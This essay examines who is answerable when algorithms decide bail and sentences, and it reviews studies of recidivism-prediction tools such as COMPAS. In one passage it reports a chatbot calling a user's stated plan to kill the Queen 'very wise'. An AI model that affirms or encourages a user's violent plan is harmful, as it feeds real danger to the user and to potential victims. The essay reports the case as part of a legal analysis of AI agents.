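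The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow thinks that nothing can be responsible unless we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or lock it up, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us, and if we would feel we had seriously wronged it should it later turn out to be innocent. Present machines fall far short of this. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but don't understand enough to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong because it is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

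The county's software has much less freedom than Sparrow's aircraft. It ranks defendants by a risk the county chose and detains those above a threshold the county set, so it is more like the artillery. By Sparrow's reasoning, whoever ordered its use is responsible for many of its errors. His argument would apply more directly to a system that set its own goals for detention.

Danaher (2016) argues that when machines harm people, the victims may look for someone to punish when nobody deserves it, a problem he calls a retribution gap. He separates this from the problem of compensation, which he thinks the law can arrange fairly easily. People who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit, and machines will cause more harm as they do more of the world's work. But machines don't deserve punishment, and their makers often won't either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly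 negligent. Even when the makers deserve some blame, it may be spread so thinly over a large team that nobody's share matches the gravity of the harm.

This gap lies between what people want and what anyone deserves. Danaher admits that a strict believer in retribution has no complaint, since no guilty person is escaping. But he worries that a public with no one to punish may pick a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that can't produce a culprit. He also thinks that opponents of retribution might see an opportunity here. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) pursues that opportunity by trying to discredit the retributive intuitions that create the gap. If it succeeds, the flooded man may still want someone to suffer for his six weeks in jail, but his wish gives the county no reason to find someone to punish.

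### Replies to the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility to some human being, there is no gap. If we can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, and it was a mistake to demand one.

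Much of this holds in the case of the flooded man. His lawyer should ask who decided to let the tool retrain itself without checks, and whether anyone considered the flood days. She will quite probably find an official or a contractor who was careless, and ordinary standards of negligence are enough to establish that. Tigard's argument implies that if everyone took reasonable care, the man has suffered a misfortune and should stop looking for somebody to blame.

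But the county jailed him on purpose, under a policy, so his case is unlike being struck by lightning. *Instrumental Robots* describes a responsibility gap as a case in which no one is responsible although it seems that someone should be. Tigard's argument shows at most that nobody is to blame. It doesn't answer the complaint that a court should never have set up an arrangement in which nobody would be responsible for jailing him. Anyone who accepts that complaint can agree with Tigard that no individual is to blame and still think that someone should have been responsible.

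Peter Königs grants that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps but thinks nobody has shown that these gaps are bad. Champagne objects in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that the term already implies a problem, so a responsibility gap that troubles no one makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers no one. Champagne may be right about the word "gap", but Königs could then speak of an absence of responsible people and ask what is bad about that.

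Suppose the county releases the flooded man, corrects the tool, pays him for his lost job and publishes what went wrong. Königs can fairly ask what having an official to blame would add. One answer is that officials who expected blame would have found the fault earlier. The county could test this, and might find that monthly audits do more good than fear of blame. Another answer is that the man deserved to have someone take his liberty seriously before jailing him. If nobody did, that was a real loss, but it came from how the county decided, and blaming someone afterwards wouldn't undo it.

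Danaher (2022) goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which two moral claims conflict and meeting one means sacrificing the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may have excellent reasons for her choice, such as the years of life each would gain, and still feel, correctly on Danaher's view, that she failed the patient who died. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that nothing was lost, by making somebody else choose, or by choosing and living with it. Giving the choice to another person only moves the burden, but a machine has no conscience, so delegating to it can reduce the burden, provided that we accept that no one is responsible for the outcome. Danaher claims this only for some cases, and he adds that certain designs make the burden heavier.

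Bail does involve a tragic choice, since a court can't protect both every defendant's liberty and every possible victim. A judge might be relieved not to have to make that choice forty times a day, but the man in jail would still bear the harm. A machine wouldn't remove the choice completely either, because someone would still have to decide how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime. And the county jailed the flooded man because of a factual mistake, not because of this dilemma. Sparing a judge's conscience is no reason to leave nobody answerable for that mistake.

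People might also volunteer to answer for harm that a machine caused. Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that they can make themselves answerable simply by undertaking to be so, much as they can give permission simply by consenting. They can do this even after the harm has happened. Suppose the county's chief judge goes to see the flooded man and says she will answer for his detention. She then owes him an explanation and has to listen to his side. If she has the authority to change the system, his complaint can also have an effect. She does not become guilty of anything, because people cannot come to deserve blame for a careful decision just by saying they do. The arrangement would be a fraud if the volunteer were a junior clerk with no power to change anything.

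Kiener (2024) rejects the idea of a gap for a different reason. He thinks that too many people are responsible. In the flooded man's case, these might include the vendor, the analyst who approved monthly retraining, the clerk who recorded the absences and the board that bought the tool. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* similarly places responsibility on the people who help design or use an opaque system. The man may find it hard to hold so many people to account, because each can truthfully say that her own contribution was small and point to somebody else. He may receive several apologies without finding anyone who can get his job back.

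An organisation might combine these pieces. Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that a group can be a responsible agent in its own right if it faces morally significant choices, can form judgements about them from evidence, and has enough control to act on those judgements. A county with a board, an audit office and a complaints procedure could meet these conditions. It could find that its tool misread the flood, conclude that jailing the man was wrong and change the policy, even if no single employee did enough to deserve the blame. This reply seems to fit the flooded man's case best, because the county made the policy under which he was jailed and can still change it.

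Blaming a county may not satisfy anyone. Danaher notes that after the financial crisis of 2008 the public wanted individual bankers to suffer, and was unhappy when only their companies paid fines. A county doesn't suffer, so anyone who agrees with Sparrow that responsibility requires being able to suffer should doubt that a county can be responsible. People who resent companies and governments presumably require only that an organisation can understand a complaint and act on it. It does that through its members, some of whom can feel ashamed of what it did.

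### Whether "human" is the right word

List also suggests that some AI systems might themselves bear responsibility, as organisations do (cited in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*). If a county can be responsible without being a human being, it seems arbitrary to say that a machine with the same abilities cannot be. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because the county relies on its people to understand the flooded man's complaint. A machine has no people in it, so it would have to understand the complaint itself.

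Being human is not sufficient for responsibility, as Sparrow's child soldiers show, and it is hard to see why it should be necessary. If a creature from another planet understood what it did to people, cared about them and could feel guilty, nobody would excuse it from blame for not being human. Strawson's account likewise depends on the kind of relationship we can have with someone and doesn't mention species. Sparrow accepts that a machine that met his conditions would be a full moral person, though he believes no machine ever will. He adds that such a machine would be useless for its original purpose, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. A court would face a similar difficulty, because it could hardly confine a moral person and make it hear bail cases constantly without considering what it owed that person.

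On this view, "human" is a proxy for a set of capacities, and for now it is quite a good one, because human adults are the only beings known to have them. Someone could still insist on a human judge for other reasons, such as the belief that a person who jails others should live under the same laws and be able to go to jail herself. That reason concerns the judge's standing as a fellow citizen, and whether it is a good reason depends on what a court does when it condemns someone.

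*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) argues that the dispute about responsibility gaps repeats an older dispute in the theory of responsibility, and that a central question in both is how much weight to give the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible just means being someone whom people can appropriately resent or thank, then a machine could become responsible as our relations with it changed. But if people should resent only those who are already responsible on other grounds, resenting a machine cannot make it responsible, and we would have to examine the machine itself for the capacities that responsibility requires.

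*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a gap defective and proposes dividing it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. A division of this kind would help the flooded man. An inquiry may help if he can't find out who was responsible, but not if nobody had enough control to be responsible.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision and even hire people online. One of his examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021. Chail had told a chatbot that his purpose was to kill the Queen, and it had replied that this was "very wise". Krook thinks that a human being who wrote the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. The chatbot could not be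 guilty, because the law requires a guilty mind and currently treats AI as software or property. Krook also considers holding AI agents responsible, but finds the idea unsatisfying for practical reasons. Those reasons are sensible for a lawyer, but they leave open whether a machine could ever deserve blame.

### Payment without blame

An institution can accept liability whatever the answers to these questions. Danaher mentions strict liability, vicarious liability and a public insurance fund. Krook also proposes strict liability, in certain cases, for people who use AI agents and companies that develop them. None of these arrangements requires the machine to understand anything or a person to be guilty. The county can compensate the flooded man for his six weeks and his lost job on the day it discovers the error.

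The rules have to be the same for people and machines, or they will have odd effects. Suppose for simplicity that the county can identify everyone it jails needlessly and pays each of them $10,000, but only if a machine made the decision. The machine's 600 mistakes then cost the county $6 million a year, while the judges' 900 cost it nothing. A treasurer would recommend keeping the judges, even though they needlessly jail 300 more people a year. If the county paid for both kinds of mistake, the judges' mistakes would cost it $9 million, and switching to the machine would save $3 million. Danaher similarly worries that too strict a standard for manufacturers might delay machines that would prevent a good deal of harm.

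Besides money, the man is owed an explanation of why he was in jail, from somebody with the authority to give one. Accountability also requires a person who could understand his resentment and who did something to earn it. If the analyst knew about the flood days and didn't bother to remove them, he can properly blame her. If everyone was careful, the county should still pay him and explain itself, but it should not offer him an analyst to blame just because he would find that easier to accept.

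## Arguments about punishment: who may condemn a person to prison

The man kept away by a flood went to jail because the county's tool counted his absence as a sign of risk, though no court had found that he did anything wrong. Suppose a jury in the same county convicts another man of burglary and a judge sentences him to two years in prison. He may sleep in the same kind of cell, but the court has also condemned him by declaring, in public and on everyone's behalf, that he did wrong.

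Detention before trial is meant to prevent harm, so the case for it rests on a prediction. Punishment is for something the burglar has already done. A county can find out whether the people it released went on to offend, but it can't find out whether two years was the right sentence, and scholars don't agree on what makes a sentence correct. The 300 needless detentions therefore don't settle who should pass sentence. The two practices overlap where courts use risk scores in sentencing, but someone who would let software decide bail can still think that only a person should sentence someone to prison.

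### Punishment as condemnation

Joel Feinberg's essay "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965) distinguishes punishments from mere penalties, such as parking fines. A large fine can hurt someone more than a night in a cell, but hardly anyone thinks worse of him for being fined. Feinberg described punishment as "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation". The attitudes may belong to the official who punishes or to the people in whose name he acts.

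Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, sets out the benefits that Feinberg saw in punishment. A state that punishes an assault disowns it with authority, shows that it takes its law against assault seriously, and clears anyone else who was under suspicion. If the state did nothing, it would seem to accept the assault, and the victim might conclude that her neighbours cared little about her rights. Robert Nozick thought that the severity of a punishment also conveys to the criminal "this is how wrong what you did was". Critics reply that a public statement could do all this without locking anyone up, so prison needs some further justification.

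Antony Duff, in *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), thinks that punishment should communicate as well as express. Communication requires someone who can understand and reply, whereas one can express contempt for a man who is asleep. On Duff's account, a trial calls the defendant to answer for an alleged wrong, and punishment then tries to bring him to see what he did, repent and make amends. Even if he refuses, the state must keep treating him as someone whom reasons could persuade.

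These accounts differ on what is required of whoever passes sentence. For Feinberg, it may be enough that the sentence expresses the public's disapproval, and a machine could perhaps convey that as well as a prison uniform does. For Duff, the sentence must come from somebody who can understand the burglar's reply, including the reply that this court has no standing to judge him.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

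Taylor imagines two judges. Judge Judy considers all relevant factors and relies only on her own judgement. Judge Joe always follows the recommendation of ProTRACTOR, the Program that Really Accurately Calculates Threats or Retribution, which is exactly as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence. Taylor admits that few real judges behave like this, though automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could push them towards it. Because the two judges' sentences are equally good, anything Joe's sentencing lacks must be in how he decides.

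Taylor's argument starts from the sentencing hearing. Judy might give a burglar a term near the legal maximum and explain that he showed no remorse, or that he knew children were asleep upstairs. She is saying that his burglary was worse than one she would punish less. Even when she gives no reasons, people can infer her view from the length of the term. Taylor thinks this condemnation is worth having even if prison itself needs some other justification, such as deterrence, because it adds no hard treatment to the burglar's sentence.

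For the hearing to condemn anyone, somebody must be in a position to condemn them, and other people must be able to observe it. Joe's court is open to the public, but Taylor doubts that anyone in it is condemning the burglar. No law requires Joe to follow ProTRACTOR's recommendations, but he has given up judging for himself. He is responsible for deciding to defer to the program, and Taylor would also blame him for unjust sentences if Joe knew it was unreliable. If the program is reliable, Taylor is inclined not to hold Joe responsible for an occasional unjust sentence, though he reports that people's intuitions differ.

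Taylor therefore rests the argument on attributability instead of accountability. Suppose ProTRACTOR has a racial bias that nobody could have detected in advance, and Joe has no such bias. The harsher sentences for black offenders would not reflect anything Joe thinks. It makes sense to ask Joe why he handed sentencing over to a program, but if a burglar asks why he got four years when the man before him got two, Joe has no answer of his own. The extra two years don't come from Joe's reasoning, so they don't express an opinion of his that one burglary was worse. Taylor concludes that Joe's sentencing as a whole does not condemn.

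### Control by judges, by human beings or by the public

Taylor looks for a condition under which a sentence that comes from an algorithm could still condemn the offender. He doesn't want to ban algorithms from sentencing. His model is the demand for meaningful human control in the debate about autonomous weapons, which is control strong enough to make a human being responsible for what a machine does. A formal power of veto isn't enough if a commander lacks the time or knowledge to use it.

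One possible condition is that the judge must have meaningful control over every sentence. Joe would then understand why ProTRACTOR produced its figure and treat it as one consideration among others. Taylor doubts that courts can ensure this. A program good enough to match Judy may be too complex for most judges to follow, and the company that makes COMPAS keeps the software's workings secret. Even judges who have the knowledge and power to depart from a recommendation may not do so.

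Meaningful human control over sentencing is an easier condition to meet, because anyone who shapes the system at any stage can be the person in control. A programmer who writes software to sentence racist attacks more harshly than thefts arguably condemns the attackers more strongly than the thieves. Taylor rejects this condition as too loose, because a programmer at a private company who despises racist attacks holds one citizen's opinion, which gives a victim little assurance that her community takes her rights seriously.

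Taylor settles on meaningful public control, which requires the people in control to be public agents, who have standing to act for the political community. Judges normally qualify, and so could the staff of a government agency that writes a sentencing program. A private contractor's employees could also qualify if the community effectively controls what they do. The contract would have to specify the program strictly enough that the choices in it were the public's. Taylor notes that a government able to write such a contract might as well write the program. If it can't limit the company's discretion, it may have to do the work itself. The program must also be explicable, which is hard to achieve with machine learning.

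Taylor argues that a private program's sentencing decisions are not the public's own, even when they happen to match the public's values. Such a match may be a reason for the public to pay compensation when the program goes wrong.

### Ryberg's reply

In a 2024 reply to Taylor, Ryberg asks why the sentencing hearing has to condemn anyone, when the jury's verdict has arguably done so already and, on Feinberg's theory, the two years in prison will do so again. Someone who values condemnation for its effects on victims would need evidence that the hearing adds to these effects, and Taylor offers none. She would also have to weigh any such benefit against those a sentencing program might bring, such as more uniform sentences and shorter waits. Someone who thinks the burglar simply deserves condemnation can point out that he gets it in prison.

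This weakens Taylor's premise without removing it. A jury convicts a reckless burglar and a desperate one of the same offence, and only the sentence shows how blameworthy each act was. Ryberg can reply that a two-year sentence conveys this however the court arrived at it, and this seems right about what onlookers will understand. But if the sentence came from a program whose reasons nobody has adopted, onlookers are mistaken to take it for the community's view of the burglary.

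Ryberg also doubts that condemnation requires feeling. Judges who sentence petty thieves all morning presumably feel very little, and some may feel pity, but they still condemn the thieves. And Joe, who has heard about the crime, might well be disgusted by it. Taylor invites this objection by describing Joe's judgements as lacking reactive attitudes, but his argument requires only that the grading be someone's considered view. A judge can think one burglary worse than another without being angry about either.

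Ryberg next gives an example against this weaker requirement. In some countries the law fixes the fine for shoplifting goods within a certain range of value. Suppose a judge tells a shoplifter that what he did was wrong and that he must pay the fine of $100. She didn't choose the amount, but it would be odd to say that she hasn't condemned him. Similarly, judges who disagree with three-strikes laws, which require long terms for repeat offenders, still condemn the people they sentence under them.

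These examples refute the claim that a sentence condemns only if it comes from the judge's own reasoning and values. They are a weaker objection to requiring public control, because lawmakers with standing to speak for the community considered shoplifting and decided on the fine. If a private company's secret model had set the $100 fine, the example would be closer to Joe's case and less convincing.

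Ryberg's last example is a president who apologises to a minority that the state has mistreated. The compensation is complicated to work out, so the government leaves it to an algorithm, perhaps one from a private firm. Ryberg finds it very hard to believe that this would undermine the apology, and he is surely right. But a president can decide what he is sorry for before anyone calculates a payment, whereas the length of a sentence is part of the condemnation. Ryberg grants that offering $10 for a terrible wrong would make the apology look insincere, which suggests that the amount of compensation carries some meaning too. In a closer parallel to sentencing, the president would let the algorithm decide how serious each wrong was and then read out the result, which would make his apology weaker, though perhaps not worthless.

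This doesn't refute Taylor's claim that Joe's grading of crimes is not his own, but that claim doesn't imply that Joe condemns nobody. Joe is a public official who knows that the burglar is guilty and can truthfully tell the burglar that he did wrong. It still seems right that someone with public standing should have graded the crimes and be able to defend the grading. This constrains private developers, but it doesn't require a judge to consider each burglar. A legislature could write a detailed scale and have software apply it, much as the chief judge set one detention threshold for her whole county.

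### Someone to argue with

A sentencing scale would trouble Duff even if a legislature wrote it, because a burglar can't argue with it. Tasioulas develops a related complaint in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, though he writes about appeal judges rather than sentencing. He understands the rule of law narrowly, as a set of formal requirements. For example, laws must be public, clear and stable, and officials must actually apply them. Machines may meet the last requirement well, because they don't get tired or take bribes. But Tasioulas thinks these requirements exist to respect people's ability to reason about what to do, so it also matters how a decision comes to agree with the law.

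An AI judge's makers may keep the explanation for its decision secret or not know it, or the explanation may be too technical for the defendant to understand. The explanation may also fail to justify the decision. Tasioulas mentions a system that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking whether there was snow in the picture, which doesn't justify calling an animal a wolf even if the system's answers were mostly right. A program can also give a good legal argument that played no part in producing its decision. This worry has become more pressing since the 2021 lecture on which Tasioulas based the chapter, because language models can now write a plausible argument for almost any criminal sentence.

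Older programs that follow written rules could avoid some of these problems, so Tasioulas adds that a defendant needs someone who is answerable for the decision. A judge can commit herself to a reading of the law and stand behind it. He accepts that the people who adopt an AI judge are answerable for adopting it, but he thinks that they owe a diffuse answer to everyone it affects, while a judge owes one directly to the person in front of her. He also values the reciprocity of a trial, where the defendant reasons about the law and the judge shows that she has considered his reasoning. (Whether the law gives anyone a right to a human decision is a separate matter.)

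Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami as saying that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even though they know a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas sees wisdom in the offenders' preference, though one psychologist's remark is weak evidence of what offenders in general want.

Many human judges fall short of Tasioulas's ideal. They make some decisions on instinct and find the reasons afterwards, and they may give a burglar only four minutes. Tasioulas replies that human judges could at least do better. A burglar whose judge wasn't listening could fairly say that this didn't help him, although he might have grounds for an appeal. Tasioulas leaves open how much answerability should count against more consistent decisions, and he accepts that machines might be acceptable in some courts. His argument supports human judges,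 but a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

A juror who convicts a burglar knows that a jury could one day try her. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, because only then is judgement a form of self-rule. They regard the criminal jury as the clearest case. A robot judge would not be open to judgement in this way, because robots cannot be put on trial. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would therefore keep some decisions for people even if machines became better at them in every utilitarian sense.

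Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that the possibility of changing places makes people merciful, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The second claim seems too strong. As Tasioulas points out, legal rules can include mercy, as when sentencing guidelines allow leniency for repentance, and software could apply such a rule. Someone would still have to decide whether the offender was really sorry, and a person who had once been in trouble would probably be better at that.

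Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. Suppose the point is to stop judges from imposing punishments they would never accept for themselves. Human judges need this check because, unlike a program, they have interests and friends to protect. If role reversal is valuable only for such effects, it may be necessary for human judges but not for machines. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can still say that citizens govern themselves when they judge one another but not when they submit to a machine, even if it treats them gently.

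Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries, argued in 2026 that a probability of guilt can't replace jurors' doubt. Her example is the film *Mercy* (2026), in which an AI judge will execute a policeman for murder unless he lowers his "guilt score" from 97.5 per cent to 92. Such a score measures only how much uncertainty there is. Jurors also have to consider its quality, and ask whether a doubt calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak. For example, a score of 95 per cent might reflect a lot of decent evidence, or one impressive witness whom a juror suspects of protecting her brother.

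Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christian jurors. They were afraid to judge and punish because they believed these tasks belonged to God. Whitman suggests that the rule of unanimity gave jurors "moral comfort" by letting twelve people share the responsibility. Chakravarti thinks jurors should feel the weight of punishing someone. But the history suggests that courts have long looked for ways to lighten that weight, and a machine's score could easily become another way to do it.

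Human beings don't always wrestle with doubt either. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes an exercise in which three AI jurors acquitted a teenager because little beyond his presence at the scene suggested that he shared the others' criminal intent. According to his defence lawyer in the real case, the judge convicted him quickly and the North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld the conviction. One staged trial can't show which verdict was right, but the quick human conviction is a poor example of the doubt that Chakravarti values.

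### The case for a sentencing machine

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, argues that a well-designed program would come closer to the just sentence than judges do. People are bad at weighing many factors at once and fall back on mental shortcuts, while a program can combine as many factors as its designers like. Thomsen concludes that, other things being equal, we ought to use the program, because we have a moral reason to use whatever method comes closest to the just sentence. Some object that every case is unique, but Thomsen replies that most of what makes a case unique, such as the victim's favourite cereal, doesn't matter. A theory of just sentencing specifies which features do. When a feature takes judgement to recognise, as mitigating circumstances do, a judge can decide whether it is present and enter the answer into the program.

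Thomsen doesn't want to use machine learning for this. A model that learns from past sentences will imitate them, and he believes that many were too harsh. Programmers should write the model by hand from a theory of just sentencing and publish it. Because theorists disagree, he suggests giving each theory a weight equal to the probability that it is true. Suppose that three theories have probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 per cent and recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The program would then impose

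0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days.

A better model would account for the many theories on which too much punishment is worse than too little, which would tend to lower the figure. But 101 days is not the right sentence under any of the theories, so it is hard to say whose view of the crime it expresses. The same difficulty arises when three judges compromise on a sentence, though they can at least explain the compromise.

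Thomsen's program could meet Taylor's demand for public control unusually well. Lawmakers could debate a published, handwritten model before adopting it, and every sentence would then follow a grading they had endorsed. But Thomsen fears that politicians who win votes by promising harsher punishment would use this control to make the model harsh, and that judges could no longer soften its effects. He concludes that we perhaps ought not to try. Taylor says little about this danger, but if the community wants excessive punishment, a program that follows its wishes more closely will treat offenders worse. Thomsen's claim that the program would come closer to the just sentence is also hard to test, since nobody can measure the distance without first settling what the just sentence is.

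Mirko Bagaric, an Australian sentencing scholar, is more confident. In "Sentencing by Computer" (2018), he and Gabrielle Wolf argued that computers could make sentencing more transparent and predictable and free it from judges' unconscious biases. The argument for uniformity is strong where outcomes depend heavily on which judge hears the case. Tasioulas mentions a study of American asylum applications in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, although the system assigned cases at random. Asylum is not punishment, but if similar burglars got one year or five depending on the judge, the difference wouldn't express the community's view of their crimes either, so people who care about condemnation should object to it as much as Bagaric does.

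Eugene Volokh's "Chief Justice Robots" (2019) proposes letting AI replace judges once a panel of expert lawyers finds its written opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Tasioulas quotes Volokh's maxim that "what matters is the result, not the process". An AI judge would have to give reasons that support its decision, but these need not be the reasons that produced it. Volokh regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and efficient results, so in his view a machine that achieved such results without them would lack nothing important. Tasioulas says the view that process has no value of its own is obviously incorrect, but this won't persuade anyone who holds it. A stronger objection is that Volokh's test measures persuasion. The panel might be persuaded by an opinion sentencing a burglar to four years and, a week later, by an equally skilful opinion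 sentencing him to two in the same case. The panel would then know that the program writes well, but not why the burglar got four years.

Zoe McCallum's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Inforrm, 2026) is a partly joking defence of AI judges. She points out that an AI judge can sit on Christmas Eve and has never called anyone "tiresome". When people object that AI systems make things up, she replies that juries do too. She also cites a study in which judges granted parole far more often after lunch. That study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole anyway, usually had their cases heard just before breaks.

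McCallum's more serious point is about bias. The share of judges who are black has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 per cent in ten years, 69 per cent of judges are over 50, and 70 per cent are former barristers. Developers can choose what an AI system learns from. Her figures also weaken the argument from role reversal, since a 60-year-old former barrister is unlikely to be tried for street robbery. The figures don't show that an AI judge would be less biased, because developers may choose its training data badly.

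In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a comment on McCallum's post, Downes (2026) agrees that people are more biased than machines but asks why it still feels wrong to be judged by a machine. He suggests that people sense countless small differences between cases that they can't put into words. If so, human judges should sometimes give better sentences than machines, and the objection to machine judges is about accuracy. That objection wouldn't explain why anyone should mind Judge Joe, whose sentences are as good as Judy's.

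### Longer sentences for predicted crimes

Another objection applies even if a conscientious human judge passes every sentence. Suppose two men commit a burglary together, are equally to blame, and deserve one year each. One scores 3 on COMPAS and the other 9, so the judge gives the man with the higher score an extra year. Clinton Castro, Alan Rubel and Lindsey Schwartz argue in "Does Predictive Sentencing Make Sense?" that no plausible theory of punishment supports this practice.

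If punishment should match desert, the extra year is unjust, because both men did the same thing. On an expressive theory, a court that imposes it falsely tells the public that one man's part in the burglary was worse. Someone who punishes to deter needs to know whether a longer term would discourage burglars, which a risk score doesn't measure. Threats may even have little effect on a man with a high score.

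Keeping dangerous people away from potential victims is a more promising justification, since the man can't burgle houses during his extra year in prison. But it doesn't explain why he must commit a crime before he can be imprisoned. If a tool gave his law-abiding cousin the same score, locking up the cousin would prevent as much harm, and nearly everyone would object. A defender can reply, as the legal scholar Norval Morris did, that what an offender deserves sets only a range of sentences. If anything from one to three years would be just for the burglary, the judge may use risk to choose a sentence within that range.

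This is probably the best defence of current practice, but it justifies the extra year only if two years would have been just for the accomplice as well. The extra year is also detention to prevent harm, and the court has to defend it on that ground. If a score of 9 meant a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, four in ten of the men given an extra year for that score would serve it needlessly.

In "Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law" (2022), Renée Jorgensen considers which facts a court may use to predict what someone will do. One complaint is that statistics violate a right to be treated as an individual. Jorgensen interprets this right as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. It doesn't rule out statistical prediction, but people must be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and act to avoid them. A man's own past convictions may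 pass this test, but his father's prison record doesn't, however well it predicts what he will do, because he could do nothing about it.

Young offenders reoffend more often than older ones, so a tool that uses age will give a nineteen-year-old a higher risk score for something he can't change. But courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, because a nineteen-year-old is less able to control his impulses and therefore less to blame. A judge who lengthened his sentence because of the score would be punishing him more for his youth, even though it makes him less blameworthy. Making the tool more accurate would not solve this problem.

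## Studies that compare human and machine predictions

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies that compared experts' judgments with predictions made by putting the facts into a formula. The predictions concerned questions such as whether a patient would recover or a parolee would reoffend, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts. William Grove and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2000 from a much larger collection of studies on health and behaviour. The formulas were modestly more accurate on average, though the two methods often did about equally well, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only a few studies.

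*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 41 studies that found statistical methods "clearly superior" at predicting violence and other crime. But most of the experts in this line of research were clinicians, and a judge who sets bail works faster and with different information.

### How well the courts' tools predict

The share of predictions a tool gets right can be a misleading measure of how well it predicts. If 5 per cent of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will is right 95 per cent of the time but useless. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties usually counting as half.

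Suppose a tool scored five defendants before their release. The two who reoffended had scores of 7 and 3, and the three who didn't had scores of 1, 4 and 6. There are six ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. The 7 is higher than all three non-reoffenders' scores, but the 3 is higher only than the 1, so the tool ranks four of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

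Real tools do about as well as the one in this example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of six tools for bail decisions, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, in which the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review of nine tools that courts use at sentencing found values from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. Even at 0.75, a tool puts about one pair in four in the wrong order.

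The AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. If all the tool's scores were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but a court with a threshold of one third would release a defendant whose score had fallen from 40 to 20 per cent. So a court also needs the tool to be well calibrated, so that, for example, about 10 per cent of the people with a predicted risk of 10 per cent reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

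Machine learning might not help much. Most court tools use older statistical methods, and the only exception in use that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find was a system at Pennsylvania's parole board, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Machine learning has beaten the older methods at predicting crime in some simulations but not in others. It helps most with images, sound and text, whereas a risk assessment usually contains only a few facts, such as age, criminal history and employment.

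All these figures depend on what counts as reoffending. Studies usually count new arrests or convictions, but many crimes are never reported, and the police make more arrests where they patrol more. A tool can therefore get a good AUC partly by predicting what the police will do. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* presents a model trained on convictions so that it would not learn from wrongful arrests. Its developers accepted that it would miss crimes that never led to a conviction. Missed court dates are easier to count because the court knows who turned up.

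### Ordinary people against COMPAS

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. As Lin and colleagues describe the study, 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS 65 per cent. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was as accurate as COMPAS.

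Lin and colleagues suspected that the design had helped the participants. The descriptions contained only useful facts, and participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Because 48 per cent of the defendants had been rearrested, a tendency to expect too much crime would not have reduced accuracy much. Lin and colleagues varied all three conditions with 645 new participants, who made 32,250 predictions about four sets of cases.

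On the original cases, participants were right 64 per cent of the time with feedback and 62 per cent of the time without feedback. The first figure confirmed Dressel and Farid's result. Feedback can't explain much of that result, because accuracy was almost as high without it, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the result was probably an artefact of the feedback.

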